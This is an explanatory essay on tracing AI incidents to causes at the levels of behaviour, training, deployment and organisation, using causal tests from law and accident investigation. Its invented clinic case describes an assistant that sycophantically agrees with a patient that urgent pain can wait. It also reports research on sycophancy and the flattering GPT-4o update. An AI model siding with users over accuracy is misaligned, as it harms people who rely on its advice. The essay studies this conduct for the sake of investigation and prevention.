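# Attributing AI incidents to near and remote causes

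## Near causes, remote causes and the levels of an AI failure

Attributing an AI incident means working out which causes produced it and how they relate to one another. An incident, following the definition in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The word "indirectly" makes this definition broad. An investigator can attribute the same harm to what the system did at that moment, how a developer trained it, how somebody set it up for use, or what an organisation decided, and all four answers may be true at once. People working in industrial safety and public health faced this problem long before people working on AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

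### The clinic example

This case is invented, and so are all its numbers. On a Saturday a patient with appendicitis writes to her clinic's AI assistant, a chat program that runs on a language model. She describes her pain and adds that it can surely wait. The assistant agrees with her. She gets treatment late, and the delay harms her. Four factors lie behind the event:

- **T** (training): the developer trained the model on a reward for user approval.
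- **P** (prompt): the assistant's instructions lacked the line telling it to refer urgent symptoms to a nurse.
- **N** (nurse): no nurse reviewed weekend conversations.
- **O** (organisation): managers brought the launch forward, which caused both P and N.

A false reassurance occurs when the assistant tells a patient with urgent symptoms that she can wait. How often this happens depends on T and P, and whether it does harm depends on N. Without nurse review, every false reassurance does harm; review prevents nine in ten of those harms.

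| Factors present | False reassurance per urgent conversation | Harms per 1,000 urgent conversations, no review | Harms per 1,000 urgent conversations, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and P | 0.30 | 300 | 30 |
| P alone | 0.12 | 120 | 12 |
| T alone | 0.04 | 40 | 4 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 20 | 2 |

The Saturday patient belongs in the first row, under "no review". The approval reward adds 2 percentage points to the rate of false reassurance when the instruction is in place and 18 points when it is missing, so "the effect of T" is not a single figure. The last row isn't zero because some patients would get a bad answer even from a system with neither fault.

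Real investigators almost never have a table like this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts how an OpenAI update on 25 April 2025 made the company's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had built the model and had all its records, but it offered only a hypothesis that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination.

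### How a language model is trained and deployed

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the model is a network of simple connected units in layers, and that training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the model makes mistakes. Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text, so that it learns to continue a passage plausibly. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on feedback from people or other models who judge its replies, adjusting the weights to make the replies judged good more likely. If the judges are users who like being agreed with, their feedback can reward agreement over accuracy. T is a reward of this kind, and researchers call the resulting tendency to side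 with the user sycophancy.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and every customer's conversations run on the same ones. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text, change from one conversation to the next.

A company that deploys the model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions included in every conversation. The line missing in P belonged there. Ordinary code, known as scaffolding, assembles the model's input and passes on its output. Tools such as a web browser or a booking system let the model look things up or act, within the permissions the company grants. Staff may also check the output. A clinic can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, but to get rid of T it would need the developer to retrain the model, or it would have to use a different one.

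### Near and remote causes

A near cause (also called a "proximate cause") has few or no steps between it and the harm. A remote cause (also called a "distal cause") brings about the harm only through other causes. Lawyers use "proximate cause" to mean a cause tied closely enough to the harm to make somebody liable, so a cause can be near without being proximate in the legal sense.

In the clinic, the reply led to the delay, which led to the injury, so the reply is a near cause. T and P each affected the patient only through the reply. N took effect after the reply, since a nurse reading the conversation could have caught the mistake before the delay caused the injury. O, the early launch, is the most remote cause, and it contributed through both the missing instruction and the missing nurse.

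These places depend on position along the causal pathway, not on dates. In *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, the philosopher of science Ross and the psychiatrist Kendler point out that one cause can come earlier than another without being upstream of it. If the developer had finished training a year before the managers changed the launch date, T would still not be a cause of O or P. Ross and Kendler call such factors parallel causes. In their example, a person's genes and a diet of processed meat each raise the risk of stomach cancer, and neither acts through the other. They also use the term for pairs of causes whose effects depend on each other, as those of T and P do in the table.

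P and N are both absences, and it may seem odd that something missing should cause anything. The oddness comes from picturing causes as things that push. Ross and Kendler prefer what philosophers call an interventionist account, on which a cause is a factor such that changing it changes the effect, whether or not anything physical connects the two. Deleted genes and a lack of resources qualify. So does P, because supplying the missing line would cut false reassurance from 0.30 to 0.04. (The but-for test puts a related question about the single case: would this harm have happened had the factor been absent?)

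### The four levels

An investigator can look for causes at four levels. *Behaviour* is what the system did in the conversation. The near mechanism is the process within that behaviour that directly produced the harmful output or action. A *training choice* is a decision about data, rewards or learning method that shaped the model before anyone used it. A *deployment condition* is a fact about the setting in which the system ran, such as its instructions, permissions, tools or human review. An *organisational decision* is a company's or authority's decision or standing practice that shaped training or deployment. The reply to the patient belongs to behaviour, T to training, P and N to deployment, and O to organisation.

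Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents differently, into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in what a system does, such as overlooking a crucial input, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. They are the causes nearest to the incident and arise from the other two kinds. Ezell and colleagues class the system prompt with training, as a system factor, because it stays the same from one use to the next. They acknowledge that some factors fit more than one category. A reward function, for example, is part of the system but also encodes the goal of a task. They advise putting such a factor wherever it best points to a remedy. That advice supports a decent case for moving the system prompt to deployment, at least in the clinic, since the people who could repair P are not the people who could repair T.

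Their three categories also have no separate place for a decision like O, unlike the aviation scheme they describe, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. That scheme runs from organisational influences through unsafe supervision and preconditions for unsafe acts to the unsafe acts.

### Three orderings that come apart

Distance along a causal chain, rank in an organisation and fineness of description are three different things. Ordering the four levels from the organisation, at the top and far away, to the model's behaviour, at the bottom and close by, is roughly right for the clinic but confuses the three. Krieger (2008), in *Proximal, Distal, and the Politics of Causation*, raised a similar problem in public health. She objected that talk of proximal and distal causes of disease conflates space, time, level and causal strength, and she wanted epidemiologists to drop the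 words. Ross and Kendler would keep them and use them only for position on a pathway. That seems the better course for AI incidents too, because investigators need some way to say that one cause worked through another.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, divided the control of a hazardous process into levels, from government through company and management down to staff and the work itself. The causes of an accident need not follow that order. In Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which a ship capsized outside a Belgian port, some branches start with the shipping company's operations managers. Others start outside the company, with truck companies that routinely overloaded their vehicles and with the design of the berths at Calais and Zeebrugge. People in separate departments, each saving costs locally, together created the conditions in which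 a single act could trigger the accident.

Small changes to the clinic example show that a person's rank does not determine their causal distance from the patient. If the clinic's director had been on duty that Saturday, read the conversation and let it pass, the highest-ranking person would have supplied one of the nearest causes. A temporary worker whose ratings contributed to the approval reward would be at the bottom of any organisation chart, yet several causal steps away from the patient.

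The level of detail in a description is harder to keep separate from the remoteness of a cause. "It agreed with her" and an account of the activations inside the model describe the same event in different amounts of detail, so moving from the first to the second doesn't take us further back along the causal chain. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and how its parts physically carry out that procedure. All three answers can be true at once, and none of them comes before the others in time.

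Scale and sequence are easy to confuse because larger-scale causes often come earlier. An *Educational note* on types of causes in epidemiology observes that one can study the harm of tobacco in populations, individual smokers, organs and DNA. The marketing of cigarettes also comes before the smoking, and the smoking before the damage to cells, so the larger-scale causes here are also the more remote ones. Ross and Kendler give an example of the reverse. Some gene variants in parents, which the child does not inherit, affect the kind of home the parents make, and the home affects how far the child gets in school. There the molecular cause is remote and the social one near. *Framing action to reduce health inequalities* reports Lundberg's objection that the popular image of "upstream" causes was originally about when to intervene, before people fall into the river, and misleads when writers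 use it for scale.

Experiments on language models show that activations, a fine level of description, cause the words that follow. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared runs in which the user had stated an opinion with plain runs in which the user had not. Copying activations at one critical layer from the plain run into the opinion run reduced the model's sycophancy, by 36% in a Llama model, and copying them the other way induced it. Such findings don't rule out the approval reward or the missing instruction as causes of the clinic's reply, because both acted through the activations.

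A finer description of a failure is not necessarily more exact. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, the vectors for siding with users on facts and on opinions pointed in nearly the same direction, and each worked about as well on the other's cases as on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion vector shifted opinion sycophancy by 59%, but the factual vector shifted it by only 19%. So "it agreed with her" may describe one internal pattern in one model and two in another. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a steering direction computed from flattering and factual agreement together did not appear to target one more than the other. An investigator who found that direction active in the clinic's model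 would learn only that it had agreed with the patient, which the transcript already shows.

Organisations can also be described coarsely or in detail. "The clinic rushed" and a minute-by-minute account of the meeting that moved the launch date can describe the same decision, at the same point in the causal chain.

### Three purposes of attribution

People look for the cause of an incident to explain it, prevent another, or decide who is responsible. They may identify different causes from the same facts depending on their purpose.

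An explanation depends on what needs explaining. Ross and Kendler illustrate this with infectious disease, where microbes explain how a patient falls ill, but access to clean water and safe work explains why illness is concentrated among the poor. In the clinic, T and P explain why the assistant reassured this patient, while N explains why unreviewed conversations end in harm ten times as often as reviewed ones. T cannot explain that difference, because the model has the same training in both.

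To prevent accidents, an analyst has to find what to change. Leplat and Rasmussen (1984), in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents*, work through a lorry crash. The driver's usual lorry had broken down, and the replacement had faulty brakes. The load was too heavy, and roadworks forced a detour that turned out to include a steep slope. The slope, the load and the faulty brakes were all necessary for the crash, so removing any one of them would have prevented it. An analyst can therefore fix something without first deciding which cause was the "real" one. Leplat and Rasmussen recommend looking for points where a change would break the sequence of events. They treat how far back to search as a practical judgement that depends on the purpose, and an analyst will typically stop at a broken part that is easy to replace.

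The clinic's table shows how many harms remain after each repair, starting from 300 per 1,000 urgent conversations. Retraining the model without the approval reward leaves 120, adding the missing instruction leaves 40, and restoring nurse review leaves 30. Keeping to the original launch date, which would have prevented both P and N, leaves 4. Removing the most remote of the four factors therefore prevents the most harm, which illustrates Krieger's point about distance and strength. This need not be true in every case, and the table omits what each repair would cost.

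Assigning responsibility requires establishing who knew of the danger, who had a duty to act on it and who had the power to do so, which the rates in the table don't show. It also calls for particular care because, according to Rasmussen, workers practically never follow written rules to the letter, since the rules cannot foresee every local circumstance. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find somebody near the event who broke a rule by following established practice. That person is likely to be punished, even where managers had long relied on the same practice to get the work done.

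## Fixing the event and testing whether a factor was a cause

### What needs explaining

Before looking for the cause of an incident, an investigator has to decide which fact about it needs explaining. In the case of the Saturday patient, the investigator could ask why she came to harm rather than getting treatment in time, or why the assistant reassured her rather than referring her to a nurse. All four factors help explain the harm. The missing nurse review does not help explain the reply, since it took effect only afterwards. The early launch does help explain the reply, but only because it led to the missing instruction.

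Philosophers call such explanations contrastive because they explain why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. Choosing a different alternative can change which causes the explanation identifies. Suppose another patient had described the same pain that morning without adding that it could wait, and the assistant had referred her. T and P were present both times, so they can't explain why the assistant reassured one patient and referred the other. Chance aside, the difference is the remark that the pain could wait. That answer is correct, and a clinic that wanted to protect itself could publish it as "the cause" without writing anything false. The investigator should therefore write down the alternative before starting, and anyone who reads the finding should check what it was.

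### Building the timeline

*Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter on investigating failures in complex technology, describes a method called multilinear events sequencing. The investigator first decides where the incident begins and ends. According to the theory behind the method, an incident begins when something disturbs a stable process and the people and machines involved fail to adapt. The chapter recommends including the immediate response, which can worsen or reduce the harm, although some authors end the incident at the last damaging event.

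The investigator then writes a block of information for each event, which gives an actor, an action and a time and leaves out adjectives and adverbs of judgement. For example, the investigator would write "The assistant told the patient that she could wait" rather than "The assistant carelessly dismissed her symptoms", which already contains a judgement. The blocks go on a chart with a row for each actor and time running along it. The investigator checks that every row is in the right order, and then checks whether the events before each event were necessary for it and together sufficient. If they weren't, a block is missing or too coarse, and the investigator needs more evidence.

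The chapter's worked example is a 1999 fire on the bulk carrier *Nanticoke*. Fuel sprayed from a filter on a generator and caught fire, either on an exposed indicator tap or on an uncovered exhaust manifold. The chart has no symbol for "either", so it records only that the generator ignited the fuel. Readers can easily mistake a vague block like that for a finding. Someone investigating the clinic could be vague in the same way by writing "the assistant" when they can't tell whether the model ignored part of the patient's message or the scaffolding never passed it on.

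Remote events fit such charts badly. The Saturday conversation has to be charted in minutes, but the training and the launch decision came long before it. According to the chapter, investigators may have to use different time scales for one incident. Absences are even harder to chart, because "no nurse reviewed weekend conversations" has no actor and no time. The method's developers eventually dropped standing conditions from their charts, arguing that a condition stays as it is until some action changes it. N would appear on such a chart only as a decision by the managers. Keeping the conditions seems better for AI incidents, because whoever has to repair P and N needs to see them.

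### The but-for test

A factor passes the but-for test if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers and safety investigators both use the test widely, according to *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (Walker and Bills, 2008), a report from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The ATSB investigates air, sea and rail accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame.

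Removing a factor means replacing it with something else. For P this is simple, because the replacement is the same set of instructions with the missing line included. Replacing T is harder. If the developer had not rewarded user approval, it would have rewarded something else, and whether the patient would still have been harmed depends on what that was. The clinic's table gives a single rate for "P alone", so it doesn't show how the result depends on the replacement for T.

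The test also counts too many factors as causes. In one of Walker and Bills's examples, a train driver arrives ten minutes late, the train leaves ten minutes late, and it hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time. Walker and Bills still don't count the lateness as a contributing factor, because it did not make the journey riskier. For them, only a safety factor, their term for an event or condition that increases risk, can be a contributing factor.

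Walker and Bills also require a meaningful relation between the factor and the accident, which they leave to the investigator's judgement. They describe a crew that takes off in a crosswind above the operator's limit and hits objects that maintenance workers left on the runway. Breaking the crosswind rule raised the risk, and the aircraft would not have hit anything had the crew obeyed it, but the wind had nothing to do with the collision.

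### Pre-emption

The but-for test can also leave out a factor that plainly did cause the harm. This happens when a backup stood ready to produce the same result, a situation known as pre-emption. Change the clinic example so that, had the assistant not reassured the patient, she would have rung a telephone advice line, and the line would also have sent her away. Four variables describe this variant, each equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

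- **A**: the assistant reassures her.
- **C**: she calls the telephone line.
- **L**: the line sends away anyone who calls with her symptoms.
- **H**: she comes to harm.

Two structural equations connect them:

C = not A

H = A or (C and L)

A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables that directly affect it. It works in only one direction. A determines whether she calls, but making her call would not change what the assistant had already told her. To work out the effect of changing a variable, the investigator sets it by hand, ignores whatever normally determines it, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

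| | A | C | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0, with C held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The but-for test compares the first two rows. She comes to harm in both, so by that test the assistant's reply was not a cause, even though it made her wait.

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of causation to handle such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), by Halpern alone, gives its third version, which has three conditions. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) restates the first as requiring that the factor and the outcome both actually occurred. Second, some change to the factor must change the outcome while the investigator holds certain other variables (possibly none) at their actual values. Third, no part of the factor can meet the first two conditions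 alone.

In the clinic variant, the patient did not call, so the investigator may hold C at 0. The last row of the table shows that removing the reassurance then removes the harm, so A counts as a cause. Holding C at 0 is legitimate even though she would have called without the reassurance, because it isolates the route by which the harm actually came about, and that route did not include a call. The investigator can only hold variables at their actual values and can't invent circumstances in which a factor would have mattered. The telephone line, for example, does not become a cause, because as long as the assistant reassures her, changing L makes no difference to H, whatever value C has.

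This result depends on including C in the model. An investigator who left it out might write H = A or L, which correctly predicts harm in every case. In that model the reply and the telephone line have the same role, and nothing shows that only one of them took effect. So whether the assistant comes out as a cause may depend on whether the timeline recorded that she never called. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the "right" one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

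The but-for answer is still worth reporting. In this variant, repairing the assistant alone would not have saved the patient, so a clinic that wants to prevent future harm also needs to know about the telephone line.

### Overdetermination and the NESS test

In overdetermination, two causes both act and either alone would have been enough. In the standard example, which Walker and Bills take from the legal theorist Honoré, two huntsmen independently shoot a third person at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither passes the but-for test. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the cause is the pair of shots, and each shot is part of a cause. Halpern notes that the things we ordinarily call causes often turn out to be parts of causes under this definition.

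The legal scholar Wright proposed a different repair, the NESS test, named for a "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it. The first shot and the victim's position were together sufficient for his death, and his position alone would not have been. The same is true of the second shot, so both huntsmen caused the death.

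In the telephone variant, L = 1 guarantees harm whatever the assistant does, so the telephone line also passes the NESS test if "sufficient" is read loosely. To exclude the line, we have to require that every step from the condition to the harm actually happened. Walker and Bills report that the NESS test does not solve all the problems of the but-for test and that few people use it. The test is closer to the structural-equation approach than it looks. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives a definition based on the test and states conditions under which that definition agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition.

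Halpern also argues there that causation involves more than structural equations, and he adds a theory of defaults, meaning what normally happens. Absences require something like this. If a nurse had read the conversation, the patient would probably have escaped harm. The same is true of a retired surgeon who lives next door to the clinic, but nobody would list his not reading it as a cause. The equations don't distinguish the two absences, but defaults do, because clinics normally have nurses, not neighbours, check such conversations. The ATSB's definition of a safety factor similarly counts something that did not happen only if it would have been appropriate or relevant at the time.

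### The probability of necessity

In the original clinic example, without the telephone line, the question has no yes-or-no answer. Removing the approval reward lowers the risk of harm without abolishing it, so nobody can tell for certain whether this patient would have escaped. An investigator can still ask how probable it is. The probability of necessity is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the factor, given that the factor was present and the harm did happen. Under two assumptions it equals

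(risk with the factor − risk without it) ÷ risk with the factor

For T, out of 1,000 urgent conversations in the conditions of that Saturday, 300 would end in harm with the approval reward and 120 without it. If the reward never protects anybody, those 120 patients are all among the 300, and the other 180 are harmed only because of the reward. The Saturday patient is one of the 300, but the table doesn't show which group she belongs to, so the probability that she was harmed only because of the reward is 180 ÷ 300, or 0.60.

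| Factor removed | Harms per 1,000 that remain | Probability of necessity for the harm | Probability of necessity for the false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (approval reward) | 120 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P (missing instruction) | 40 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| N (no nurse review) | 30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| O (early launch) | 4 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The last two columns give the answers to the two questions from the start of this section. O's two figures differ because N has no effect on what the assistant tells the patient. Each figure is the answer to a separate but-for question, not a share of one harm, so the figures don't have to add up to 1.

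The calculation must take into account that the harm did happen, which is easy to forget. Without T, 88 per cent of urgent conversations would end harmlessly, but this does not show that without T the harm "would probably not have occurred". The same reasoning would make the colour of the chat window a cause, because a different colour would leave the risk at 300 in 1,000, and 70 per cent of conversations would end harmlessly. For the colour, the formula correctly gives (300 − 300) ÷ 300, which is zero.

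The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that cases with and without the factor do not differ in some other way that also affects the risk. The clinic's rates meet this condition by stipulation. A real clinic's comparison of weekend and weekday harms might not, because people who write at the weekend may be sicker. The clinic would then attribute to the missing nurse some harm that was caused by the severity of their illness.

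The other assumption, that the factor never protects anyone, is doubtful for T. A model trained on approval would also agree with users who are rightly alarmed and send them to hospital, whereas a less agreeable model might tell a few of them not to worry. Suppose that T would have protected 20 of the 120 patients harmed without it. Then only 100 of the 300 patients harmed with T would have come to harm either way, and the probability of necessity rises to 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67. Without confounding, protective effects can only raise the true figure, so 0.60 is a minimum.

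The 0.60 is also an average over all urgent conversations. This patient volunteered that her pain could wait, and a habit of agreeing does harm with messages like that. The figure is probably higher for patients who write this, but the table doesn't list them separately.

### The ATSB's tests

The ATSB has turned the but-for test into a procedure. A factor contributed if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been avoided or less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. Investigators put a suspected factor through up to three tests.

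The test for existence is whether the factor was present. Direct observation is the best evidence, but symptoms and known sources of the factor also count. Walker and Bills warn against circular arguments, such as inferring poor training from a worker's lack of knowledge and then explaining the lack of knowledge by the poor training. An investigator of an AI incident could easily make the same mistake by inferring an approval reward from the assistant's agreeable reply and then citing the reward to explain the reply. The developer's training records, or tests of the model on other conversations, would be independent evidence.

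If the factor existed, investigators test for influence by assessing whether it affected the accident or another contributing factor. They consider whether it was present at the right time and place, whether it was large enough, whether the problem went away when somebody removed it, and whether something else explains the problem as well. They set out the evidence in a table, which must include all the evidence against the finding. After a Metro 23 aircraft crashed near Lockhart River in Queensland in 2005, the ATSB had no cockpit voice recording and decided it could not make a finding that poor teamwork in the cockpit played a part, though many experts might have guessed that it did.

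A factor that existed but fails the test for influence is then tested for importance, meaning whether it deserves further study anyway, perhaps because it has occurred often before or because nothing would catch it next time. The telephone line in the pre-emption variant is an example, since it did not affect this patient but would send the next caller away. The variant also shows a weakness in the procedure. Because the definition is a but-for test, the assistant's reply fails the test for influence on the harm. One remedy is to investigate the false reassurance itself as the event, so that T and P can count as contributing to it.

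### The 66 per cent threshold

In 2008, the ATSB used "probably" to mean a likelihood of more than 66 per cent, a figure it took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change after briefly using 75 per cent. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* now gives 66 per cent or more, and places the standard between the civil courts' balance of probabilities and the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt".

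In the clinic, P, N and O are well above this threshold. T, at 0.60, is below it, although it would meet the civil standard of more likely than not. So two investigators could agree on every fact and rate but disagree on whether to list the approval reward as a contributing factor. The one who left it out would probably still mention it as what the ATSB now calls an "other factor that increased risk". The ATSB warns that a factor in this category may well have contributed, and that often there was too little evidence to decide.

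At the inquest into the Lockhart River crash, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), the Australian regulator, argued that the 66 per cent threshold was too low. The ATSB had criticised CASA's own oversight. *Defensible Analysis* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that the Queensland State Coroner commended the ATSB's framework with a few exceptions, including the use of such a figure for human behaviour. In his findings, which Walker and Bills quote, he wrote that a calibration suited to physical or chemical processes "may have no application to the vagaries of human behaviour". He also saw no good reason to demand the same certainty for every possible cause. Australian courts require stronger evidence when a finding is more serious or inherently less likely.

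Walker and Bills reply that they never meant the figure as a precise measurement. It shows roughly where "probable" lies between "more likely than not" and "certain", and any other standard, including the coroner's own, would require the same kind of judgement. That seems right, but it doesn't make borderline findings reliable. Walker and Bills call the practical difference between 75 and 66 per cent minimal, and T misses the threshold by less than that. We can distinguish 0.60 from 0.67 here only because the table is invented. In a real case, the sensible course is to report that a factor fell near the line and explain what evidence would move it.

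Their best argument against varying the standard is that it would distort comparisons between accidents. Under a standard that rises with the seriousness of the finding, the same error by two crews could count as a contributing factor in a harmless case but not in a fatal crash. Statistics on what causes accidents would then be misleading. They also point out that Australian law bars the use of ATSB reports in civil and criminal proceedings, which limits the harm a mistaken finding can do. An investigator whose report lacks this protection has more reason to follow the coroner's advice.

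### Judging each link separately

A factor can qualify by contributing to another contributing factor, which allows ATSB reports to include remote causes. Walker and Bills call this the link-by-link approach. The traditional approach, which courts and coroners use, judges each factor by its relation to the accident itself.

Their example is a ship that runs aground. A shift roster leaves the first mate tired, the tiredness leads to a mistaken action, and the action grounds the ship. If, for illustration, each of these three links has a probability of 0.7 and the links are independent, then each link passes the 66 per cent threshold and the roster is a contributing factor. But the roster made the difference to the grounding only if all three links held. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34, which falls short of even the civil standard.

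This figure depends heavily on the links being independent. If the links tend to hold together, perhaps because a roster bad enough to cause exhaustion also makes a serious mistake more likely, the probability for the whole chain can be as high as 0.70. If they tend to exclude one another, it can be as low as 0.10. Stronger links also raise the probability, to 0.73 for three independent links of 0.9.

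A remote cause can have a strong relation to the harm, as O's score of 0.99 shows. An investigator who looks only at single links can miss a cause that works through more than one nearer factor. Suppose that a decision had a 0.5 probability of being necessary for each of two nearer factors, independently, and that both factors were necessary for the harm. The decision fails the test at each link. Yet the probability that the harm depended on it is 0.75, because the decision had to be necessary for only one of the two factors. The ATSB's definition covers this case, since a factor can also qualify by its direct relation to the accident, but the investigator has to check that relation as well as the single links.

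The argument for the link-by-link rule is that prevention needs remote causes, which the traditional approach tends to leave out. Correcting a roster can protect every crew that follows it, while correcting one first mate protects one ship. But the further back investigators go, the harder it is to prove a connection to a particular accident. The ATSB's predecessor required a near-certain relation to the accident, and its lists of significant factors rarely included anything about organisations. Walker and Bills also cite a study of American commercial aviation accidents in which few of the factors in the official reports concerned safety controls or organisations. This fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because the investigators may not have looked for such factors. Even CASA, commenting on a draft, accepted that the link-by-link approach was preferable if prevention was the only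 aim.

The obvious drawback of this approach is that readers misunderstand the findings. After the Lockhart River report, CASA's chief executive publicly denied that CASA had caused the errors on the flight deck, which the report had not claimed. The report had found that weaknesses in CASA's oversight contributed to its failure to detect problems in the airline's safety management, which were connected to the crew's actions through several further links. CASA later objected that nobody could explain such a chain in a one-page press release, let alone in a few seconds of television.

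The rule's results also depend heavily on how strong each link has to be. The sociologist Hopkins requires each link to be more likely than not, and finds high-level causes in many industries. Three independent links that barely meet his standard give the whole chain a probability of about 0.13, and Hopkins accepts that such factors are causes only in a weak sense. Ladkin, who works on formal methods of accident analysis, requires near-certainty at each link and seldom traces causes back to the organisation.

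Walker and Bills hold that a hazard's importance depends on the risk it poses in future, not on how much it contributed to one accident, so the ATSB does not rank contributing factors. By that reasoning, the report could include the roster as a hazard worth fixing, using the test for importance, without a claim that it probably contributed. One practical reason they give for wanting the stronger label is that they often meet organisations that see no need to change anything that did not "directly contribute" to the accident. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the factor was a cause.

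The rule is easier to defend if the report gives both the strength of each link and a rough estimate for the whole chain. Walker and Bills concede that one could claim at most that the grounding "may" not have occurred without the roster.

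## Finding the near mechanism in the system's behaviour

Many explanations that seem to name the near mechanism of a failure only redescribe the output. The typical example is "The model hallucinated." A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true, so this explanation restates the error without identifying its cause. "The assistant was sycophantic" has the same problem if the only evidence is that it agreed with the patient.

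"The model hallucinated" fits every wrong answer equally well and doesn't predict that any particular change would help. By contrast, if the assistant reassured the patient because she wrote that her pain could wait, deleting that remark should make false reassurance rarer. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, attributed the remarks to "distributional bias". With fuller records, investigators could be more precise, for example by finding out whether the instructions to human raters had biased the feedback used in training.

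### Keeping the case replayable

To test a prediction like the one about the patient's remark, the investigator has to run the system again as it was that Saturday. The investigator needs the exact version of the model, the system prompt, the scaffolding code, all tool outputs, and the full text that reached the model. That text may differ from what the patient saw on her screen, because the scaffolding may have cut her message or added to it. The investigator also needs the settings, especially the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and the random seed, a number that determines the outcome of those chance choices.

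Systems that act through tools are harder to preserve, because websites and databases change. Ezell and colleagues advise developers to record a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the system uses the tool.

Companies may not keep these records for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the Saturday patient complained after six weeks, the clinic's own copy might be the only one left. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period if investigators need them, and set a longer period from the start in settings where incidents are more likely or could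 be severe.

### Replaying and changing one thing at a time

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program running it usually picks among them partly by chance, so the same message can get different replies. At the clinic's failure rate of 0.30, an investigator who replayed the Saturday conversation once would have a 70 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and might wrongly conclude that the original failure was a fluke. Even with ten replays, the investigator would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

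The remedy is to replay the case many times, change one thing, replay it the same number of times, and compare the rates. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example. They are based on the assumption that the patient's conversation is as risky as an average urgent one, although her remark probably makes it riskier.

| Version replayed | Replays | False reassurances | Rate | Margin of error |
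|---|---|---|---|---|
| As on Saturday | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | ±0.06 |
| Missing instruction added | 200 | 8 | 0.04 | ±0.03 |
| Model trained without the approval reward | 200 | 24 | 0.12 | ±0.05 |
| Both changes | 200 | 4 | 0.02 | ±0.02 |

The margins are for 95 per cent confidence and come from the formula 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of replays. Adding the missing instruction lowers the rate by 0.26 (±0.07), so chance is not a plausible explanation. But 200 replays are too few to show whether the approval reward still matters once the instruction is in place, because the difference is only 0.02 and its margin is ±0.03. Narrowing that margin to ±0.01 would take about 2,200 replays of each version.

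Separately, the two changes lower the rate by 0.26 and 0.18, which adds up to more than the 0.30 there was to remove. They must prevent some of the same failures, so the investigator should also try them together. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents that uses a similar procedure. The system replays confirmed failures where feasible, varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. When it cannot isolate the cause, it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown" to avoid training the model to work around a broken tool.

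The investigator can vary the patient's message in the same way. Deleting "it can surely wait" also shortens the message, so replacing the phrase with a neutral remark is worth trying too.

Replay has limits even when the records are complete. It tests only the assistant's reply, so it can't measure the effect of the missing nurse review on the harm. In a longer conversation, the patient's later messages respond to the assistant's original replies, so if a replay produces a different reply, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits and someone has to invent what she would have written next.

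### Four kinds of cognitive error

An investigator can't vary everything, and the framework of Ezell and colleagues helps in choosing what to vary. Their system factors cover training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompts and scaffolding. Their contextual factors cover the task definition, the tools and the information available. They divide cognitive errors by whether observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution failed.

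The clinic's assistant may have given no weight to the description of the pain, which would be an error of observation. It may have considered the pain but not connected it with appendicitis, an error of understanding. Or it may have identified the danger but still gone along with the patient's wish to wait, an error of decision-making. An error of action execution would be a botched attempt to alert a nurse, but the transcript shows no attempt.

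Without further tests these labels are guesses, and "the assistant made a decision-making error" can explain as little as "the model hallucinated". One test is to give the model the same symptoms in a fresh conversation, without the remark, and ask how urgent they are. If it reliably rates them as urgent, decision-making becomes the more likely fault. This isn't proof, because a model may recognise a danger when asked about it directly and still miss it in an ordinary chat.

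Ezell and colleagues also set out which records bear on which kind of factor. In condensed form:

| Records | What they bear on |
|---|---|
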